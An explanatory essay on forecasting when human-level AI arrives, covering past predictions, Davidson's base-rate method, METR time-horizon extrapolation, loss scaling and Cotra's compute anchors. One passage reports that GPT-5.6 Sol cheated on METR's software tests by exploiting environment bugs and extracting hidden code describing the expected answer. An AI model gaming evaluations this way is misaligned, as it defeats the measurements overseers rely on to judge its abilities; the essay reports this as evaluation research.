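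Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In his most quoted forecast, from 1960, he said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser found that Simon also said people would keep their advantage in jobs involving rough terrain, personal service or certain kinds of problem-solving. Simon was talking partly about what machines could do and partly about what it would be profitable to have them do, which are different thresholds.

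The most extreme forecast of the period may have been made up. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was fit to roam the moon for months. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

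More cautious forecasts were easy to find even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years, but 42% thought it would take more than fifty. John McCarthy, who had helped start the field, said that it would take 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, and that he wanted the Einsteins first. In 1977 he estimated that it would arrive in five to 500 years.

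After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as something they might soon see. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used has only three from 1971 to 1992. All three extended trends in computing power, and two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec. AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, but companies were mostly excited about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Researchers remembered the earlier disappointment, and in 1984 they held a panel on how to avoid an "AI winter".

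A few of the field's founders promised human-level AI in the 1950s and 1960s, but most of their successors avoided the subject for twenty years, so the story that experts have promised it every decade is wrong.

### Why so many forecasts said twenty years

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That range is suspicious because it is close enough to interest an audience but far enough away that the forecaster may never have to answer for it. If people always say "twenty years", their predicted date moves one year later every year and gives no information about when human-level AI will arrive.

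Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives, in time to benefit from it. They found little sign of this. They also found that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and that predictions that had already failed looked like those that could still come true.

The result about experts came from a spreadsheet mistake, which Grace noticed in 2016. The published data did not separate experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, so an AI researcher who had built a model was counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that this was an error. The resemblance between failed and open predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction could have failed by 2012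 only if its date had passed. That excludes anyone who said in 1990 that AI would take fifty years.

The forecasts in the collection were not very independent either. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of them by source. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (He counts another 29 as "other", but this must be a slip for 19 if the total is 65.) Yudkowsky belonged to the futurists' group, and contractors for his institute put the collection together. People who read the same mailing lists tend to give similar dates, so a cluster of forecasts at twenty years may partly reflect what one group believed around 2000.

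Anna can't use this history to reliably correct her forecast. If she moved her dates later because Good and Simon were too early, she would be relying on a handful of people who worked with computers millions of times weaker than today's. But the record is a reason for her to distrust any forecast of about twenty years that comes without an argument.

### Turning a base rate into a date

Anna could count how often people succeed at projects like building human-level AI instead of grading old forecasts. She would need a reference class of similar past projects and a base rate, which is how often those projects succeeded. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy worked out how to do this for AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021).

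Davidson imagined someone who knows when researchers began trying to build AGI and that they haven't succeeded, but nothing about how AI has progressed. This person first needs a probability that the field would succeed in its first year. To estimate it, Davidson looked at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had tried to build, inventions that transformed society, and famous mathematical conjectures. His best guess was about 1 in 300, and he thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable.

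Each year of failure is a little evidence that the problem is hard, so the chance for the next year should fall. If the first-year chance is 1/*k*, the method sets the chance after *n* failed years at

1/(*k* + *n*).

Davidson adapted this from a rule by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In Laplace's version, *k* is 2, which would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the field's first year. That is absurdly high for a hard technology, so Davidson chose *k* based on the reference class.

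Take 1956, the year of the workshop that gave AI its name, as the start. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 years without success, so the chance for 2027 is 1/370. The chance of no success in 2027 is 369/370, the chance of none in 2028 after that is 370/371, and so on. Over ten years, the chance of no success is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379,

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%.

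This depends heavily on the first-year chance and much less on the start date:

| Start of the attempt | First-year chance 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1837, when Charles Babbage described a general-purpose computer | 3.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 1956, the first AI workshop | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 2012, when neural networks began to win at image recognition | 8.1% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Anna may find a first-year chance easier to judge if she converts it into a chance over fifty years. Under this formula, a field that starts at 1 in 300 has about a 14% chance of succeeding within its first fifty years, and one that starts at 1 in 100 has about a 34% chance. If she thinks a third of comparable projects succeed within fifty years, she should use the left-hand column.

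The same formula gives a whole spread of dates. With a start in 1956 and a first-year chance of 1 in 300, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2067, 50% by 2395 and 90% by 5347. For every year that passes without AGI, the median moves two years later, since the year itself is gone and the problem also looks harder. (Good's dates slipped at the same rate in the 1960s, though he wasn't using a formula.)

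The 2395 date is a poor basis for planning because the method deliberately ignores everything people have learned about AI since the field began. It would give the same answer if GPT-6 Astra didn't exist. It also counts a year in the 1970s, when few people worked on AI, the same as a year in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Davidson therefore tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years. If the amount of research grows by 10% a year, the next ten years will contain about 1.6 times as much research as all the years before, which raises the chance of success in that decade. After combining several versions, he put the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

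Davidson's formula also leaves out intermediate stages. In the example of the ten abilities, an AI with none of them is on average 29 years from having all ten, and an AI with eight is 15 years away. The formula counts both as failures and lowers the chance of success equally for each. This makes less sense for a project that can be half finished than for a treasure hunt, where searchers who haven't found the chest have learned only where it isn't.

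It is most useful as a starting point. Anna gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, or odds of 1 to 1. The basic version gives 2.6%, or odds of about 1 to 37. To get from 2.6% to 50%, she has to believe that the AI progress she has seen is about 37 times as likely if human-level AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Starting from Davidson's 8%, she needs a factor of only about 12. Neither factor is absurd, given that AI now helps to prove new theorems, but she has to defend whichever one she uses with evidence about how fast AI is improving.

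## Extending a measured trend to a date

Davidson's formula doesn't account for how good AI has become, so Anna needs another source for that evidence. Ordinary tests provide it only for short periods. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon get nearly full marks on each new test, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR got around this by timing how long each task takes a person, which puts one-minute and eight-hour tasks on the same scale. If the length of task AI can do keeps doubling at a steady pace, Anna can extend the trend to the length she cares about and read off a date.

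### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate. METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current version uses 228 tasks, nearly all of them to do with software. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the procedure:

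1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and it uses an expert's figure.
2. Each AI attempts the same tasks from the same instructions, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The time the AI takes doesn't count.
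3. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve passes through 50%.

In METR's original version, the curve for each AI is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

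METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, the two points fix the curve, with α ≈ 2.34 and β ≈ 0.585 when *t* is in hours. On this curve the model succeeds on about 91% of one-hour tasks and 12% of tasks that take a person a month. So a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do everything a person does in two days, or that it always fails at anything longer. (The 12% is a guess, because METR had hardly any tasks near that length.)

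Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of the series up to February 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

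The series on the original tasks ends with the last of these points, which METR added in May 2026. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

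### From a doubling time to a date

Let *h* be the current horizon, *H* the target and *D* the doubling time. Getting from *h* to *H* takes log₂(*H*/*h*) doublings, so the wait is

*T* = *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

METR's first extrapolation used a target of 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. Going from 16 hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.0.

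The doubling time depends on which years the line covers. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks. On that data the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The number of days to each target comes out as follows:

| Doubling time | Work-month, 50% success | Work-year, 50% success | Work-month, 80% success | Work-year, 80% success |
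|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 300 | 620 | 510 | 830 |
| 4 months | 410 | 850 | 700 | 1,140 |
| 196.5 days | 665 | 1,370 | 1,130 | 1,830 |

If Anna extends the trend from 1 April 2026, she gets a date between January 2027 and January 2028 for AI to complete work-month tasks with 50% success, and a date between December 2027 and the end of 2029 for work-year tasks.

Because the 16 hours is a lower bound, the dates in the 50% columns may be too late. If the true horizon were 32 hours, each of those dates would be one doubling time earlier.

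Requiring 80% success adds about 2.4 doublings, because the calculation then starts from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This delays the date by 211 days at the fastest rate and 465 at the slowest. Naam gives the 80% horizon as four hours, which would shorten the delay by about a third of a doubling. The calculation assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, says their rates have been similar, but the gap between them varies from model to model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, a gap of 3.4 doublings, one more than for Mythos Preview.

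### Why small errors in the rate become large errors in the date

An error in the starting point shifts the forecast date by the same number of doublings for any target, whether a month of work or a year. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time.

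An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings. If each doubling takes one month longer than Anna thought, the work-month arrives 3.4 months late and the work-year seven months late. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is reassuring about METR's arithmetic. But starting the line in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half, and Anna can't determine which line to extend by reanalyzing the human times.

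METR's first trend has already proved much too slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes and the doubling time at about seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 16 hours after 3.1 doublings, or 22 months, in February 2027. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours about a year after o3's release. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reported that the seven-month trend put AI at month-long tasks by 2030, two or three years later than the table above. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed some of the tasks in between.

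Progress also doesn't arrive at the same speed every month. A common way to describe this is a random walk with drift. The logarithm of the horizon rises by μ doublings a year on average, and luck pushes it up or down by a typical amount σ over one year. If the target is *a* doublings away, the time to reach it has

mean = *a*/μ and variance = *a*σ²/μ³.

After the expected wait of *a*/μ years, the horizon is typically about σ√(*a*/μ) doublings ahead of or behind the trend by chance. Making up one doubling takes 1/μ years, so the error in the date is typically about σ√(*a*/μ)/μ years. Squaring that gives the variance, *a*σ²/μ³. Because μ is cubed, halving the rate of progress makes the variance eight times as large, while the expected wait only doubles.

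Anna doesn't know μ either. If her estimate of it has a standard error of *s*, the variance becomes approximately

*a*σ²/μ³ + *a*²*s*²/μ⁴.

The second term grows with the square of the distance. Take μ = 3, which is a four-month doubling time, and an invented σ of 1. With two years of data, *s* is σ/√2, or about 0.7. The typical errors (standard deviations) in months are then:

| Target | Average wait | Error from luck | Error from not knowing the rate | Both together |
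|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 13.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Work-year | 27.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 |

Overestimating the rate shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true rate is two doublings a year instead of three, the work-year comes 14 months later than Anna expects, but if it is four, it comes only seven months earlier. If there is a real chance that progress will stop, the average wait has no finite value, so she should report the median instead.

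J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested this kind of forecast in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They collected the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels. At many points in the past they forecast later costs using only the data available at the time, then compared the forecasts with what happened. For a forecast τ years ahead from *m* years of data, a simple random walk gives errors in the logarithm of cost with variance proportional to

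τ + τ²/*m*.

The first part of the error comes from luck and the second from misjudging the rate. The two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. The theory described the real errors well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for good years tending to follow good years, which makes the errors larger. A forecaster who trusts only the AI data since 2024 should therefore expect misjudging the rate to be her main source of error for anything beyond about 2028.

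Their evidence is helpful, but it comes from technologies that are easier to forecast. Solar panel prices are measured in dollars per watt, a unit that still works when panels get cheap. Also, the technologies with long records are mostly ones that kept improving.

### When the measure runs out of tasks

METR can put an upper limit on its estimate of an AI's ability only if the AI fails some tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the result a lot.

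Lee reports that the uncertainty had grown by February, when METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five hours to 66. That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a month of work. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real.

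The next measurement, of GPT-5.6 Sol, was unusable because the model cheated. METR (2026) counts an AI as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated Sol's 50% horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating attempts. The largest figure would mean that AI had already passed the work-month, and the smallest would put Sol behind Claude Opus 4.6. METR considered none of these figures reliable and didn't think Sol was far ahead of other leading models.

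By September METR was also using other evidence. To judge how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

The obvious fix is to add longer tasks, and METR added some in November. But timing people on them is hard, because four attempts at a month-long task would take 668 hours of skilled work, and some of the people would fail. As tasks get longer, METR will probably have to rely more on estimates of how long people need.

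A tenfold increase in task length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that tasks of two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes. Difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the easy range lies between GPT-4's horizon of four minutes and o1's of 40 minutes, so some of the growth between them may exaggerate how much AI improved. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

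Another possible bias would make METR's chart understate AI progress. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. That alone would hardly change the doubling time. But if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, the human times for those tasks are too short, and AI has been improving faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

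### When the trend bends

Even a perfect measure gives the wrong date if progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months, and that each later one takes 10% less time, the same time, or 10% more:

| Each doubling takes | Days to a work-month | Days to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 365 | 635 |
| The same time | 410 | 850 |
| 10% more time than the last | 465 | 1,150 |

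Anna would need a long time to tell from data which row she is in. After three doublings, the first row is only about five weeks ahead of the second, and the third is five weeks behind. With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, she couldn't tell the three rows apart. The first row also can't continue forever, because the horizon would become infinite after about 1,220 days.

The best evidence of a bend in the trend comes from METR's November report on Anthropic, which uses a different measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines many test results into a general score for AI models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power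 hadn't caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but was very uncertain about that figure.

Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. The two readings lead to different dates. At a four-month doubling time, a work-year is 28 months away. A one-off jump of one doubling would bring that down to 24 months, whereas a rate 1.9 times as fast would bring it down to 15.

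METR gave two reasons for caution, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in that conclusion.

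The trend's speed has also surprised people who follow it professionally. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, wrote that the software forecasts she made on 14 January 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later. This is a reason to take acceleration seriously, but a month of surprising results could be a one-time jump, a lasting change in the trend's slope, or noise.

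### A software horizon is not human-level AI

Anna's threshold covers 20 occupations, and METR's horizon covers software. Even within software, METR's tasks differ from most jobs. Witkin, who thinks the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers, lists differences that METR has acknowledged. A program can score every task, no task involves other people or AI agents acting on their own, and few tasks have penalties for mistakes or limits on resources. A programmer on a real project has to find out what the customer wants, and a bad change can delete the customer's data. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

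METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared the trend in software with trends in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The horizons differed between tests by a factor of more than 100, although METR warned that many of the data were less robust. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, which would take more than two years at four months each.

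The November update found a similar weakness in research. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America gives the same reason Anna gave for the order of her stages, that companies can most easily train models on work a computer can mark.

Records of real work suggest how much this matters for the date. Naam's 80% horizons for real work were 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He compared them with the horizons that METR's scale would predict for the latest models. He had to estimate those predictions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which about five points had corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizons for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

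A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stayed the same, a four-month doubling time would put every date about 20 months later, but the trend would still reach the target. Naam argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied, and a slower rate delays distant targets more than near ones. Four or five months is a short period for estimating a rate, though, and Naam had to adjust the figures for ambiguous instructions and broken tools.

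Anna gave AI agents a 50% chance of finishing week-long software projects by 2032. A working week is 40 hours, which is 3.7 doublings from METR's 3 hours 6 minutes. At the measured pace, agents would reach that length with 80% success between February 2027 and March 2028. Starting from the 16 minutes of real work in October 2026 takes 7.2 doublings and gives a date between July 2028 and September 2030. Her median is later than both ranges. She should bring it forward unless she expects AI to improve more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, as Naam reports, or expects the trend to slow down.

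Her date for human-level AI doesn't follow from either line, because the slowest of her 20 occupations could lag far behind software. Some forecasters use the time horizon as one input to a larger model, and others ask panels to predict it, but both groups still have to decide how to extrapolate from software to other kinds of work.

### Why falling loss does not date an ability

AI companies have a smoother trend than the time horizon. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the training loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

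*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A lower score is better. Companies usually calculate the score on text they have kept out of training. They can often predict fairly well how far it will fall when they use more computing power and data, so extending its trend to a date seems natural.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of some of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce important new results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability (geometric mean) of 37%, and the later model gave it 47%. No one could infer from that ten-point increase alone that the later model would produce new theorems.

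The post's writer, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky agreed. Mowshowitz quotes his reply in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

A long task needs many correct steps, so steady improvement on each step looks like almost no ability and then, quite suddenly, a lot of it. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes a 100-step task without an error 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. To predict when the sudden gain will come, a forecaster would have to know how many steps the task has and how many mistakes the AI can repair.

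Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found another reason that test scores are hard to predict in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They studied multiple-choice tests, where a model gets a mark if it gives the right option a higher probability than each wrong one. A model that gives the right option 30% gets the mark if the three wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if they get 40%, 20% and 10%. So a forecaster has to predict how a larger model will divide probability among the specific wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that each step in turning raw probabilities into test scores weakens the relationship between performance and the size of the training run.

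*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reached a similar conclusion after re-examining published attempts to predict larger models' scores on particular tasks from smaller models. Scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Abilities can also grow while the loss stands still. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years separate them. Over that period METR's horizon went from four minutes to about six hours, a factor of 90. Most of the gain came from training that followed the prediction stage and from letting models reason at length, and OpenAI says that such reasoning doesn't reduce the loss. (OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between the two models, which may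 distort the comparison.)

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and writes that he doesn't know what they will be. Anna could extend OpenAI's figures to estimate when a model will reach that loss, but she still wouldn't know whether the model could do an accountant's job.

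## Building a forecast from estimated parts

Some forecasters start from computing power instead of loss. They estimate how much of it human-level AI would need, often by studying the brain, and then calculate when AI developers will be able to afford that much.

If the largest AI project today uses an amount *C*, human-level AI needs *R*, and the available amount grows *g*-fold each year, the wait in years is

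*T* = log₁₀(*R*/*C*) / log₁₀ *g*.

Nobody can measure *R* before human-level AI exists, so forecasters have to argue for a value.

### Moravec's comparison of brains and computers

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Hans Moravec recalled that his laboratory's mainframe in the early 1970s was far too slow for even simple robot vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only the theory was missing. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and concluded that the brain did about a trillion (10¹²) operations a second, a million times as many as the computers he could use.

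His later estimates began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, calculated as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
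3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

Moravec compared his estimate of the human brain's computing speed with the speed of Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at about a thirtieth of the speed he estimated for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he gave no separate evidence for that fraction.

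His forecasts changed like this:

| When he made it | Operations a second | Who would pay | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A programme like those of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Anyone with $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Anyone with $1,000 | 2020s, or about 2030 |

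The date moved more than 40 years later, but Moravec's higher estimate of the brain's computing power accounts for only about ten of those years. His chart showed the cost of transistors falling 100-fold per decade, so needing 100 times as much computing power adds one decade. The remaining three decades or more come from waiting for the price to fall from a few billion dollars to $1,000, because he no longer expected anyone to pay for the project.

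According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected that supercomputers would do ten trillion operations a second by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive around the same time. He was right about the hardware, and by his own account several supercomputers had passed that speed by 2004, but human-level AI did not follow.

### Cotra's biological anchors

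Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. Training a modern AI model, in which it learns from examples, takes far more computing power than running it, but in 1988 most AI programs had no separate training phase.

In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the cost of training a "transformative model" and when a developer could afford it. She defined this as an AI whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When she posted the draft, she asked readers not to share it widely because it might contain errors and didn't represent Open Philanthropy's view.

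She measured training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10²³. Epoch AI summarises her six guesses, or anchors, for how many a transformative model would take with the methods of 2020:

| Anchor | What training would take | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
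| Short-horizon network | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
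| Evolution | All the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because it implied that a program trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, would have had a substantial chance of being transformative.

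The three network anchors depend on how long it takes to find out whether a change to the network helped. (Cotra called this the effective horizon length, which is different from METR's time horizon.) The calculation is

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

Yudkowsky's essay quotes figures of about 10¹⁶ operations a second and 10¹³ training updates. If each update uses an example lasting 1,000 seconds, the total is 10¹⁶ × 10³ × 10¹³ = 10³² operations.

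Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each amount:

- Better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years.
- The price of computing power would halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

For each year, she multiplied the chance that developers could afford the computation each anchor required by that anchor's weight, then added the results. This gave transformative AI a 10% chance of being affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

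A simple calculation roughly reproduces Cotra's median. Algorithms and prices each improve about 1.32-fold a year and spending grows 1.41-fold, for a combined growth of 2.5-fold a year. Getting from GPT-3's 10²³ to the medium-horizon anchor takes 11.5 factors of ten, or about 29 years, which gives 2049. The close match is partly luck, since she expected spending to grow faster before 2025 and put limits on all three trends.

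### How the growth rates set the date

Suppose Anna thinks that human-level AI needs a billion times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, and a billion is nine factors of ten. If computing power grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the gap closes in

9 / log₁₀ 15 ≈ 7.7 years.

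If each grows only 2-fold a year, effective compute grows 4-fold and closing the gap takes about 15 years. A tenfold mistake in Anna's brain-based estimate of the requirement would move her date by ten months in the first case and 20 in the second, but a mistake about growth could move it by seven years.

Cost also limits the fast version. If prices fall as Cotra assumed, spending must grow 3.8-fold a year for computing power to grow 5-fold. If spending starts at $1 billion, an invented figure, the final training run would cost about $27 trillion, nearly the yearly output of the United States. Under Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP, or about $300 billion, spending would stop growing after 4.3 years. Effective compute would then grow only 4-fold a year, and the gap would take about 11 years to close instead of 7.7.

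### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks this whole approach fails. In his essay, written as an imaginary conversation with Moravec and later forecasters, he argues that the date of AGI depends on three things:

1. how much computing power is available
2. how much people know about building AI
3. how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge

Forecasters can extend a graph of the first, but they have no good graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third. Ignorance of either one is enough to ruin the forecast.

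Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing the current minimum.

Yudkowsky thinks we can't use the brain's computing power to estimate how much AGI will need, because AI uses computing power so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks comparing computation seems more sensible than comparing watts only because people know less about how brains and future AIs use computation.

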